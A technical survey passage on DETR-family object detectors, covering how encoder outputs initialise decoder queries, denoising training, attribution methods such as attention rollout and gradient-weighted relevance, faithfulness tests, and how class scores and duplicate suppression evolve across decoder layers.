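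**Two-stage Deformable DETR.** The encoder's class head only separates foreground from background, so its loss requires a token to show whether it belongs to an object, but not the object's category. Each selected box becomes a query's initial box, and the query's position vector encodes the box's coordinates. The variant scored 46.2 AP, against 45.4 for the same model without proposals.

Papers differ on whether the query's content comes from the encoder. Zhu and colleagues describe only the boxes and the position vectors as coming from the proposals, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *DINO* that the two-stage model computes both position and content from the selected encoder features. If the content does come from those features, a query could contain category information before the decoder runs; otherwise it could contain little about the category beyond what the box's size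 and position suggest.

A model called "Deformable DETR" may or may not have this encoder head. In the source code of the detection library MMDetection (*deformable detr*), generating proposals from the encoder is optional and off by default.

**Efficient DETR** has an encoder head that predicts full categories, with 91 scores per token. Each selected token's box becomes a query's position, and its vector of 256 numbers becomes that query's content. The model applies the same class head to both the encoder tokens and the decoder's output. "Bus" must therefore correspond to the same direction in both, because one weight vector has to detect it in both.

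*Efficient DETR* tests the two kinds of starting information separately, in models with three encoder layers and only one decoder layer:

| What the encoder supplies to the query | AP | AP50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32.1 | 50.1 |
| Centre of the box | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Token vector | 41.1 | 60.8 |
| Centre of the box and token vector | 42.0 | 60.5 |
| Whole box and token vector | 43.0 | 60.9 |

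The token vector alone raises AP by 9.0 points, more than the box centre does. This gain can't be attributed to category information alone, because the vector also encodes position and the head predicts the token's box from it. The gain does show that the encoder's output contains much of what one decoder layer would otherwise have to collect, in some mixture of category and box information.

The models in this table used a foreground-or-background head on the encoder. Replacing it with a head that predicts full categories raised the last model's AP from 43.0 to 43.8. *Efficient DETR* hypothesizes that category supervision strengthens the category information in the tokens. The small gain is at most weak evidence against this. Even with the simpler head, each selected token becomes a query, and the loss from the final class head already reaches it through just one decoder layer.

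With its full training recipe, the detector scored 44.2 AP using one decoder layer, 44.9 using two and 44.1 using six. The original DETR, by contrast, improved with every decoder layer. First-layer predictions from the two kinds of model are not comparable, because the detector's queries start from encoder predictions, while DETR's start empty.

The DINO detector (unrelated to the self-supervised vision model of the same name) uses mixed query selection. The model computes the queries' positions from the selected tokens' boxes, but the queries' content vectors are learned and identical for every image. Zhang and colleagues argue that a selected token's vector can mislead the decoder, since it may cover several objects or only part of one. Training still applies the same loss components to the encoder's predictions as to a decoder layer's, including the category loss, so the encoder head has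 to predict categories.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced full selection with mixed selection, AP rose from 46.5 to 47.0 while AP50 stayed at 64.2, so the improvement seems to come from more accurate boxes. Leaving the encoder's content out of the queries did no visible harm, presumably because the decoder could recover it through six layers of cross-attention. With only two decoder layers, DINO lost 3.0 AP. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small size of this loss to the good starting boxes, and compare it with a drop of 13.8 in another detector, Dynamic DETR.

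The designs so far differ as follows.

| Detector | What the encoder head predicts | Query position at the start | Query content at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original DETR | no head | learned | zeros |
| Encoder-only DETR | categories and boxes, as final output | no decoder queries | no decoder queries |
| Basic Deformable DETR | no head | learned | learned |
| Two-stage Deformable DETR | foreground or background, and boxes | from encoder boxes | accounts differ |
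| Efficient DETR | categories and boxes | from encoder boxes | from encoder tokens |
| DINO detector | categories and boxes | from encoder boxes | learned |

*Hybrid Proposal Refiner* (2024) interprets the whole family as a refined Faster R-CNN in which the encoder proposes regions and the decoder categorises and adjusts them. This describes two-stage Deformable DETR well, but it fits Efficient DETR and DINO less well because their encoders have to predict categories before the decoder begins.

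### Category labels as decoder input

DINO also adopts denoising training, which feeds categories into the decoder as input. *DN-DETR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and attributes part of DETR's slow training to the matching step. Early in training, a small change in the predictions can pair a query with the bus in one epoch and with a pedestrian in the next, so its target keeps changing. Denoising training adds queries whose targets are known in advance.

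The method corrupts each annotated object's box by shifting its centre and rescaling its sides, and sometimes replaces the object's category with another. A learned table then converts the category into a vector, called a label embedding, which becomes the query's content. The corrupted box gives the query's position. For example, a denoising query made from a bus with a box 100 pixels wide might start 15 pixels too far to the left, with the embedding for "train". Its target is still the original box and "bus". Because the query was made from that bus, its loss can be computed without first matching it to an object.

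To correct the label, the decoder has to compare it with what cross-attention brings in from the image. Some labels are false, so the decoder cannot just copy its input, but it can learn to use it as a hint. An attention mask keeps the ordinary queries from attending to the denoising queries, which could otherwise leak ground-truth information through self-attention. The mask also keeps different corrupted copies of the same objects from attending to each other. The ordinary queries start with an embedding that stands for an unknown category. The denoising queries are needed only during training.

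The DINO version makes two queries from each object, one with a slightly displaced box and one with a more strongly displaced box. The model is trained to recover the object from the first and to predict "no object" for the second, which teaches it to reject a poor starting box near a real object.

In DINO's tests, AP was 45.1 without denoising, 47.4 with 100 ordinary denoising queries, and 47.9 with 100 pairs of its new denoising queries. AP depends on both boxes and labels, so these figures do not show how much the label embeddings contribute.

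Such a decoder has learned to process queries that already contain a category when they enter its first layer, which the original DETR's first layer never receives. Label embeddings also give researchers one vector per category with a known intended meaning. An experimenter could insert the vector for "train" into a query located on a bus and count how many layers the decoder takes to correct it.

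### What a loss on the encoder does and does not establish

Efficient DETR and DINO are trained to make object categories readable from the encoder's output, so a probe that finds categories there would mostly confirm that the training worked. The same result in the original DETR would be a discovery, because its encoder is not directly trained to do this. Two-stage Deformable DETR is in between, because its encoder tokens are trained to predict objectness, but only its decoder is trained to predict categories.

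The head reads only the last encoder layer, so a category loss does not determine at which earlier layer "bus" becomes readable. It also does not determine how the decoder uses the tokens. Efficient DETR uses the category scores to choose which tokens become queries, but the later cross-attention could either copy "bus" from a token or assemble it again from windows and wheels. Experiments that disable parts of a trained model give more direct evidence about this, and in 2025 researchers ran them on the original DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO.

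Losses also complicate comparisons between encoder and decoder. The argument in *Efficient DETR* that auxiliary losses explain much of the decoder's greater sensitivity to lost layers rests on Deformable DETRs with a ResNet-50 backbone and 100 queries, each trained separately:

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Auxiliary losses in the decoder | AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 41.5 |
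| 1 | 3 | yes | 39.8 |
| 3 | 1 | none possible | 32.2 |
| 1 | 3 | no | 28.3 |

(*Efficient DETR* lists the model with one decoder layer as having the decoding loss, but its only decoder layer is also its last, so there is no intermediate prediction for an auxiliary loss to score.)

Switching off the auxiliary losses lowers the AP of a model with one encoder layer and three decoder layers by 11.5 points, to 28.3. A model with three encoder layers and one decoder layer, also without auxiliary losses, scores higher, at 32.2. This is good evidence that the decoder's apparent importance depends heavily on where the training losses are.

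It is weaker evidence of how much each part would contribute under equal conditions. The table doesn't include a model with three layers of each kind trained without auxiliary losses, or any model with losses on the encoder layers. The 11.5 points also don't separate category errors from box errors.

### Text in place of fixed categories, and current detectors

All the detectors above have a class head with one learned weight vector per category, so they can only output categories from their training set. Open-vocabulary detectors replace these vectors with text embeddings, which a language encoder computes from words such as "bus" or "red umbrella". The logit for a category is then the similarity between the object's vector and the text embedding, and a user can add a category by typing its name. OWL-ViT (2022) does this without a decoder, comparing each image token's vector with the text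 embeddings. Grounding DINO (2023) extends the DINO detector by letting image and text tokens exchange information in the encoder. It then selects the image tokens that best match the text. The category information in its encoder can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the image.

Real-time detection transformers in use in 2025 and 2026 keep many of these methods. Researchers at Baidu introduced RT-DETR in 2023, and it has had several successors. It scores its encoder tokens for every category and starts its queries from the boxes and vectors of the 300 highest-scoring tokens, much as Efficient DETR does. It also keeps deformable cross-attention and denoising training. To save computation, its encoder applies self-attention only to the coarsest feature map and combines the maps with convolutions.

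Roboflow's RF-DETR, released in 2025, uses the DINO detector's mixed selection, in which queries get their boxes from the image tokens but have learned content. Its backbone is DINOv2, a successor to the self-supervised vision model that is also called DINO. This backbone is a transformer, and RF-DETR has no separate encoder between it and the decoder. The tokens that the first class head scores, and any category information in them, therefore come from the backbone through a small projection network.

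## Tracing a predicted category back to image regions, 2021 to 2026

An attribution map for DETR marks the image tokens that raised one query's score for one category, such as "bus". DETR's published attention maps show where one query attends, but they don't separate the evidence for each category. If a query ends with a probability of 0.84 for "bus" and 0.04 for "person", its attention weights are the same for both, although a passenger's face in a window might raise one score and lower the other.

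### Attention rollout

Attention weights also become harder to interpret in deeper layers, because each token already mixes information from many input tokens. To measure this in text, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

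Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, tracks how information mixes from layer to layer. It averages each layer's attention over the heads to get a matrix W, replaces W with 0.5 W + 0.5 I, where the identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. This raised the last layer's correlation to 0.71. They still advise caution because the method relies on many simplifying assumptions about how information moves.

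Take a detector with one encoder layer, one decoder layer, one head and one query. The image has two tokens, one on a bus and one on the road. In the encoder, the bus token gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the road token, while the road token gives 0.5 to each. The query then gives 0.3 to the bus token and 0.7 to the road token. Rollout turns the encoder matrix into rows of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.75). Multiplying the query's weights by it gives

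- bus token: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.415
- road token: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.585

Rollout ranks the road highest, and it would do so for "person" or "no object" as well. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) criticize rollout for this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. They add that it can't separate tokens that raise a score from tokens that lower it, because attention weights are never negative.

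### The relevance rules of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map specific to a category by weighting attention with gradients. Let y be the score to explain, such as one query's "bus" logit, and let A be a layer's attention matrix. The gradient ∂y/∂A gives, for each weight in A, how fast y would change if that weight grew. For every attention layer, the method computes

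Ā = average over heads of (∂y/∂A ∘ A)⁺

where ∘ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe such products as a first-order approximation to what each weight contributes to the output. The approximation is good only where the model behaves roughly linearly.

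The method keeps three relevance matrices. T records how much each image token has drawn on every other image token, Q does the same for the object queries, and M records how much each query has drawn on each image token. Before any attention, each vector contains only itself, so T and Q start as identity matrices and M starts at zero. The method then goes through the layers in order:

- after each encoder self-attention: T ← T + Ā T
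- after each decoder self-attention: Q ← Q + Ā Q and M ← M + Ā M
- after each cross-attention: M ← M + Q̄ᵀ Ā T̄

The bars on T and Q denote a normalisation that subtracts the identity, divides each row by its sum, and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues introduced it because multiplying by gradients makes the entries of Ā small, so without it each token's relevance to itself would outweigh the relevance it received from other tokens. The finished map for query j is row j of M.

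In the two-token example, suppose the gradients of the "bus" logit are (0.5, −0.2) for the bus token's encoder weights, (1.0, 0.2) for the road token's, and (2.0, 0.5) for the query's cross-attention weights. The calculation runs as follows:

1. In the encoder, Ā has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.1). The zero replaces 0.4 × −0.2.
2. Adding the identity gives T the rows (1.3, 0) and (0.5, 1.1).
3. Normalisation turns these into (2, 0) and (0.83, 1.17).
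4. In the cross-attention, Ā is (0.3 × 2.0, 0.7 × 0.5) = (0.6, 0.35).
5. With a single query and no decoder self-attention, Q̄ drops out, and M = 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.35 × (0.83, 1.17) = (1.49, 0.41).

The bus token has 79 per cent of the relevance, although it received only 30 per cent of the query's attention. This is because the "bus" logit is more sensitive to the bus token, and the road token had taken in information from the bus. If we traced the "person" logit instead, the attention weights would stay the same but the gradients would change. If the bus token lowered the "person" score, its entry in the cross-attention's Ā would be zero.

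### The segmentation test

To compare attribution methods on DETR, Chefer and colleagues treated each heat map as a guess at the object's outline. They ran a DETR model on COCO's 5,000 validation images and kept the queries with a class probability above 50 per cent. For each query, they split the map into foreground and background with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates the values into two groups. They enlarged the foreground to image size and scored it against COCO's hand-drawn masks. This is called weakly supervised segmentation, because the model was trained only on boxes and categories, without masks.

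Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum overlap from COCO's usual 0.5 to 0.2 because thresholded heat maps are often patchy. They also left out small objects. At 0.2, a map that marks only a fifth of a bus and nothing outside it can count as correct. They report that with a stricter minimum, the other methods did only slightly better than chance, while their own scored two to three times the chance level.

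| Method | AP | Medium objects | Large objects | Average recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Partial LRP | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 5.6 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Transformer attribution (2020) | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Relevance rules (2021) | 13.1 | 14.4 | 24.6 | 19.3 |

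(Grad-CAM weights activations, here attention maps, by their gradients. LRP, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes an output score backwards through the network. Partial LRP uses it only to weight the heads of the last attention layer, and Transformer attribution is the method from the group's 2020 paper.)

The relevance rules score clearly higher, mostly on large objects. But a segmentation score measures how well a map fills an object's outline, not whether it shows what the model used. If a query got its category from a giraffe's head and hooves, a map showing only those parts would be accurate about the model but score poorly as a mask. This may partly explain raw attention's low score on large objects.

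Chefer and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. AP fell to 11.7 without the normalisation, and to 11.5 when they dropped the self-attention matrices from the cross-attention rule, leaving M ← M + Ā. Most of the score therefore comes from gradient-weighted cross-attention, and tracing how the encoder had already mixed the tokens adds little.

### ODAM and the 2026 method

ODAM applies gradients to feature maps instead of attention weights. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, start from a layer whose output is a grid with many channels Fₖ and compute

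H = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂y/∂Fₖ) ∘ Fₖ )

where Φ smooths the gradient over neighbouring cells and ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Grad-CAM, the older method it builds on, averages each channel's gradient over the whole image, so its map for one person tends to light up every person in the picture. ODAM keeps a separate gradient for each cell and can explain a single detection. For DETR, Zhao and Chan applied it to the last stage of the ResNet-50 backbone, before the encoder.

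ODAM can explain any output of a detector, so it can explain the category and each side of the box separately. In FCOS, a convolutional detector, Zhao and Chan found that the category maps highlighted the centre of the object, while the box maps highlighted its extent. This resembles the contrast that *Decoupled DETR* reported between category and box attention. But Zhao and Chan ran their numerical tests mainly on convolutional detectors and showed DETR only in example images.

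Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures*, compared ODAM with the 2021 rules on DETR and added a simpler method of their own. Their term "heterogenous" covers cross-attention and any self-attention that follows it, where information from two sources has mixed. They keep the two sources separate throughout and leave out the normalisation, so that the cross-attention update becomes

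M ← M + Ā T

In the two-token example this gives (0.96, 0.39), or 71 per cent for the bus token. One version of the method keeps only positive gradients, as the 2021 rules do. Another uses the gradients' absolute values. Cui and colleagues repeated the segmentation test with Otsu's threshold and again with 0.3 times that threshold, which marks more of the map as foreground:

| Method | AP at Otsu's threshold | AP at 0.3 × Otsu's threshold |
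| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance rules (2021) | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ODAM | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Cui and colleagues, positive gradients | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| The same with the normalisation put back | 13.2 | 7.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, absolute gradients | 8.0 | 9.1 |

The 2021 rules score higher than both versions of the simpler method at Otsu's threshold, but lower than both at the lower threshold. Cui and colleagues argue that the normalisation adds noise and that Otsu's method happens to favour noisy maps. In one photograph, the 2021 map for an oven also highlights the pizza, while Cui and colleagues' map does not. Their score of 11.6 without the normalisation nearly matches the 11.7 that Chefer and colleagues reported for the same omission. The two groups therefore agree on the measurement but disagree on whether the extra 1.5 points mean a better explanation.

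Cui and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold because it made the masks look most like the original heat maps, so the argument for this lower threshold is not independent evidence. Still, a ranking that reverses with the threshold can't be used to decide which map is more faithful to DETR. The absolute-gradient version adds to the doubt, because it has the highest AP at the lower threshold even though it treats a token that lowers the "bus" score the same as one that raises it. The test therefore measures how well a map covers the object, and provides little evidence of whether the map is specific to the category.

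### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model relied on. Deletion tests remove the supposedly most important image regions first, and the model's confidence should fall quickly. Insertion tests start from an empty image and add the most important regions first. Chefer and colleagues ran similar tests on an image classifier and on two models that answer questions about pictures, but not on DETR. For LXMERT, one of the question-answering models, the area under the accuracy curve in the deletion test was 51.1 with their rules, 54.2 with raw attention and 57.2 with rollout (lower is better). The methods rank in the same order as for the masks at the top of the table, but the gaps are far smaller.

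In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) tested five detection transformers. They explained only detections with the right category and with confidence and overlap both above 0.5. They compared their own method, EIVE, with ODAM and with D-RISE and VPS, two methods that repeatedly hide parts of the image, but not with the 2021 rules. EIVE uses no gradients. It takes the final query that best matches the object and combines that query's cross-attention maps from all six decoder layers, giving the most weight to places highlighted in every layer. The scores below are areas under the curve of class confidence on COCO. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

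| Method | DETR insertion | DETR deletion | DINO insertion | DINO deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.098 | 0.966 | 0.075 | 0.495 |
| ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 0.246 | 0.319 |
| VPS | 0.238 | 0.796 | 0.281 | 0.317 |
| EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 0.318 | 0.322 |

ODAM does much better here than its 1.9 AP as a mask would suggest, so the two kinds of test measure different things. EIVE does as well as the others or better, although the category affects its map only through the choice of query and the weight given to each layer. Covering a bus removes the evidence for "bus" along with everything else about the object, so any map that highlights the bus will do well. EIVE's result therefore doesn't establish that cross-attention locates the evidence for the category, although it may.

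Such tests also have weaknesses. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) reports that, for image classifiers, common faithfulness measures do not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random scores. It proposes a measure that compares pairs of pixel groups, checking whether differences in their scores match differences in their influence on the prediction. By this measure, using gradients and combining several layers, as the 2021 rules do, made attention-based explanations markedly more faithful.

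In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied models other than detectors and checked only the direction of an input's effect. They removed the input with the largest score and counted a violation if the model's confidence moved the wrong way, for example by rising when a supposedly helpful region was removed. On a set of questions about images, raw attention failed in 40 per cent of cases and attention multiplied by its gradient failed in 6 per cent. Using the gradient's size without its sign gave a failure rate of 25 per cent, which is evidence against using absolute gradients to find regions that support a category. The 2021 rules were among the better methods for transformers but still produced some violations.

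The wider dispute began with language models. According to Liu and colleagues, two groups found in 2019 that inputs with large attention weights are not necessarily important, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be a faithful explanation in certain cases. Eggen and colleagues accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output, but argue that the weights contain explanatory information that other methods can use. The evidence from DETR fits this view fairly well, since attention helps locate the object, but none of these comparisons tested whether attention separates the evidence for "bus" from the evidence for a rival category such as "lorry". One test would be to make a map for each of the two categories from the same query, delete the image regions where the maps differ, and see which category's score falls.

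### What the maps can say about layers

M adds up relevance from all six decoder layers, and T has already combined all six encoder layers. A detector that forms "bus" in its second encoder layer could therefore give the same map as one that assembles it from wheels and windows in its fifth decoder layer, with the relevance spread over the bus in both cases. A good mask shows that the evidence lies on the object, but it doesn't show which layer first represents the category.

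The Ā of a single layer is more specific, but it measures how sensitive the final score is to that layer's attention. A layer could have high values because it passes on wheel and window features that only later layers turn into a category. Researchers need other methods, such as reconstructing the image from a layer's activations, to see what that layer contains.

Cui and colleagues' absolute-gradient maps highlight only the object being explained. They infer from this that DETR's feature extraction selects the target object rather than first extracting the features of all objects. This is unlikely for the encoder, because its single output has to serve every query. A map for one query shows only what that query used, so it leaves out whatever the encoder computed for the others.

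Xiang and colleagues report that 77 per cent of EIVE's map for DETR lies inside the object's annotated box, compared with 26 per cent of ODAM's. EIVE maps the encoder's output tokens, while ODAM maps the backbone's output. The backbone may spread evidence for an object over its surroundings, and the encoder may then gather it into the object's own tokens. But the difference could also arise because EIVE suppresses scattered attention by design, and gradients at the backbone may be noisy. Applying one method at both depths, with the same smoothing, would help decide between these explanations.

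## Reading the predicted class after each decoder layer, 2023 to 2026

To see how a query's score for a class such as "bus" changes across decoder layers, researchers can run an image through the detector, save every query's vector after each layer, and apply the final normalisation and the class head to the saved vectors. Each layer updates the queries in place, so slot 17 holds the same query throughout, and its six sets of scores form a sequence. Unlike a relevance map, which adds up all the layers, this method gives a separate result for each one.

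Language model researchers use a similar method, often called the logit lens. Training usually fits a language model's output layer only to the last layer's vectors, so a strange prediction at an early layer may just mean that the layer stores the information in another form. DETR largely avoids this problem because its auxiliary losses penalise wrong predictions after every decoder layer. *D3ETR* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a chain in which each layer's prediction refines the one before.

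The original DETR's decoder layers share one class head, so a change in the "bus" score between layers can come only from a change in the query's vector. Deformable DETR's official code also shares one head in the basic model, but it gives each decoder layer its own copy when the model refines boxes from layer to layer. A fair reading then requires using each layer's own head, so part of any change in the score may come from differences between the heads.

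### The retained query and its rivals

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Quantifying the Reliability of Predictions in Detection Transformers*, applied the final head to every decoder layer while studying which of a detector's many predictions users can trust. They tested four detectors trained on COCO: Deformable DETR, the DINO detector, UP-DETR (a DETR with unsupervised pre-training) and Cal-DETR. In *Cal-DETR*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023) changed the training of several detection transformers to make their confidence scores more accurate. Park and colleagues chose their settings on 1,000 of COCO's validation images and tested on the other 4,000. They also used 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, with and without simulated fog.

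The Hungarian algorithm matches each annotated object to one final prediction. In images that the detector handles well, the confidence of the query that produced it rises from layer to layer while that of the other queries stays low, so the gap between them widens. In difficult images, the matched query's confidence does not rise, and the other queries' confidence stays the same or rises slightly. Park and colleagues illustrate these patterns with sample images, not averages over a dataset, so how often each occurs remains unclear.

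Several queries often end up on the same object. Park and colleagues found that the unmatched ones usually finish with an accurate box but a score that is far too low for it. This fits DETR's loss, which gives an unmatched query the target "no object" but no target for its box. If the object is a bus, training lowers the query's score for "bus" without pushing its box off the bus. The detector thus reduces several plausible predictions to one mainly by changing class scores.

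The reduction is less complete when objects are hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues looked at photographs of two cats, two giraffes and two people, and at synthetic images in which people and dogs overlapped by different amounts. When the two objects looked distinct, the original DETR and Deformable DETR usually made one confident prediction for each. When the objects overlapped heavily, the models made several moderately confident predictions, and Deformable DETR seemed to do so more often. Park and colleagues interpret this as hedging against a wrong match.

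### Calibration with and without the suppressed queries

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of its predictions with 0.8 confidence are correct. The usual measures are based on how many predictions are correct at each level of confidence. They do not penalise missed objects, so a detector can score almost perfectly by keeping only a few very confident predictions.

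Park and colleagues' alternative, object-level calibration error, starts from the annotated objects:

1. For each object, take the kept predictions whose boxes overlap it enough.
2. Average their class probabilities.
3. Compute the squared error between this average and the right answer (the Brier score). An object with no overlapping prediction gets an error of 1.

Suppose a detector keeps one prediction on a bus, with a score of 0.9 for "bus" and 0 for every other category. The error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If it also keeps a suppressed duplicate with a "bus" score of 0.1, the average "bus" score falls to 0.5 and the error rises to 0.25, although both boxes are on the bus.

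Park and colleagues used this measure to compare three ways of choosing which predictions to keep. Lower errors are better, and these are the results on COCO:

| Predictions kept | UP-DETR | Deformable DETR | Cal-DETR | DINO detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above a confidence threshold | 0.276 | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.436 |
| The 20 most confident | 0.358 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.479 |
| Those left by non-maximum suppression | 0.358 | 0.535 | 0.624 | 0.521 |

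The best thresholds were between 0.20 and 0.35. Non-maximum suppression without a threshold kept most of the matched predictions but often left several times as many unmatched ones. A score of 0.1 from a suppressed query is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that its box contains a bus.

The suppressed queries' scores still help indicate how well the detector performs on an image. Across COCO images, the average confidence of the matched queries correlated positively with the detector's AP on the image (0.50 to 0.67, depending on the model), while that of the unmatched queries correlated negatively (−0.57 to −0.61). Park and colleagues attribute the negative correlation to uncertainty about which query should report an object, which leaves the others with higher scores. Crowded images may also contribute, since they contain more objects for queries to respond to and are often harder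 to get right. In the foggy street scenes, the negative correlation was much weaker, between −0.18 and −0.24.

### How self-attention lowers a duplicate's score

A query can only be a duplicate in relation to another query, so lowering a duplicate's "bus" score requires information about the other queries, which decoder self-attention provides. *MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-attention treats the queries as an unordered set, so two identical queries receive identical updates, and no number of layers can give them different scores. In the original DETR, the queries have different learned position vectors, which rules out an exact tie. But the decoder still has to turn a small difference between two queries into a large difference between their scores.

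Lee and colleagues built a detector that leaves this work to its last decoder layer. The first five layers train with one-to-many matching, in which up to six queries can count as correct for the same object, so these layers produce duplicates on purpose. The last layer then removes them:

1. It sorts the queries by their highest class score.
2. A mask lets each query attend only to queries with higher scores, and to ten learned vectors called true positive tokens.
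3. A duplicate attends to the better query on the same object. The resulting update cancels part of the vector that the residual connection has preserved, and the duplicate's prediction moves towards background.
4. The best query on an object finds no better one there. Its attention goes to the learned vectors, and it stays almost unchanged.

The last layer has no cross-attention and does not change the boxes, so the queries receive no new information from the image there. If a "bus" score falls in this layer, the other queries must have caused the drop.

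Lee and colleagues also scored the predictions after every layer, with and without non-maximum suppression:

| Decoder layer | AP | AP after non-maximum suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.1 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 49.7 |
| 6 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

Without non-maximum suppression, AP falls over the first five layers even though the underlying predictions improve, because more and more good duplicates count as errors. It then rises by 38.4 points in the last layer, which receives nothing from the image. The right-hand column shows that the fifth layer's queries already had the categories and boxes. The last layer mainly chose among them, although the middle column alone would suggest that it recognises most of the objects.

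This demonstration uses a purpose-built model. An ordinary detection transformer trains every decoder layer with one-to-one matching, so each layer gathers evidence and suppresses duplicates, which makes the two effects harder to separate. However, ordinary self-attention can perform at least much of the same function as the masked version used by Lee and colleagues. When they replaced the masked version with ordinary self-attention, AP was 47.7.

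Nearby queries may interact most soon after the first decoder layer. In *LP-DETR*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modified decoder self-attention so that each layer learns how much weight to give to local, medium-range and global relations between boxes. The three weights were similar in the first layer. From the second layer the local weight exceeded 0.9, and in deeper layers it fell to 0.24 while the other two rose to about 0.4. Early suppression of duplicates would produce this preference for close neighbours, but so would other uses of local context, and Kang and colleagues did not track class scores.

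### What a falling "bus" score can mean

Park and colleagues derive how a query should set its scores if it is uncertain whether it will be matched to an object. Let P be the probability of the match, t(c) the probability that the object belongs to category c, and w the weight of the "no object" term in the loss. The scores that minimise the expected loss are

score for c = g(P) × t(c)

score for "no object" = 1 − g(P)

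g(P) = P / (P + w(1 − P))

In DETR, w is 0.1. For an object that is a bus with probability 0.9 and a lorry with probability 0.1, the ideal "bus" score is 0.90 when P is 1, 0.82 when P is 0.5, 0.47 when P is 0.1, and 0.08 when P is 0.01. The score falls only because the query is less likely to be the one that reports the object, and it remains nine times the "lorry" score in every case.

The formula describes an ideal prediction, which a trained network may only approximate. It also assumes DETR's softmax and loss. Deformable DETR and the DINO detector score each category independently and use a different classification loss, so the formula fits them less exactly.

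The following invented scores show how this could look across six layers. Queries A and B both predict accurate boxes for the same bus.

| Decoder layer | A: bus | B: bus | B: lorry | B: no object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
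| 6 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.95 |

Both "bus" scores rise at first as the queries take in information from the image. A's score then exceeds B's, which falls to a tenth of its peak. B may still represent a bus after layer 2, because "bus" keeps 90 per cent of the probability that B gives to real categories, and raising the "no object" logit alone would produce the whole decline.

If B's prediction had changed from "bus" to "lorry", the score for "lorry" would have risen by as much as the score for "bus" fell. Dividing each category's score by the total for all real categories therefore helps to distinguish a change of category from suppression. It can't distinguish a suppressed query from one with no object in its box, since a query on an empty road might also give most of its tiny remaining probability to "bus". Telling those two apart requires checking whether B's box still lies on the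 bus and whether another query there has a high score.

### A richer start and a weaker first layer

Duplicates also complicate the comparison of first-layer accuracy between detectors. *ASAG* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) scored the predictions after the first decoder layer in two trained versions of Deformable DETR, each with six decoder layers. One version starts its queries from learned vectors, and the other starts them from the encoder's best proposals, a two-stage method called dense initialisation.

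| Start of the queries | Layer scored | AP | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | 6 | 46.2 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Learned | 1 | 37.9 | 23.1 | 41.9 | 49.1 |
| Dense | 6 | 46.9 | 29.4 | 50.1 | 61.6 |
| Dense | 1 | 33.7 | 23.1 | 38.4 | 41.1 |

With learned queries, the gap between the first layer and the last is 8.3 points, close to the 8.2 in the original DETR. With dense initialisation, where queries start with information about the image, the gap is 13.2 points. The dense version has the better last layer but the worse first layer. Its first layer matches that of the learned-query version on small objects but scores 3.5 points lower on medium objects and 8.0 points lower on large ones.

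Fu and colleagues conclude that the encoder's proposal step helps the full detector by giving the encoder more training signal, not by providing a better starting point. They also suggest that the image tokens face two conflicting demands. A head that scores every token favours features that respond evenly over the whole object, because any token on the object might have to report it. A decoder with learned queries favours features that highlight a few distinctive parts. In their maps of the length of each token's vector, the densely initialised detector fell between these two types. They hypothesise that six decoder layers can handle this compromise but one cannot.

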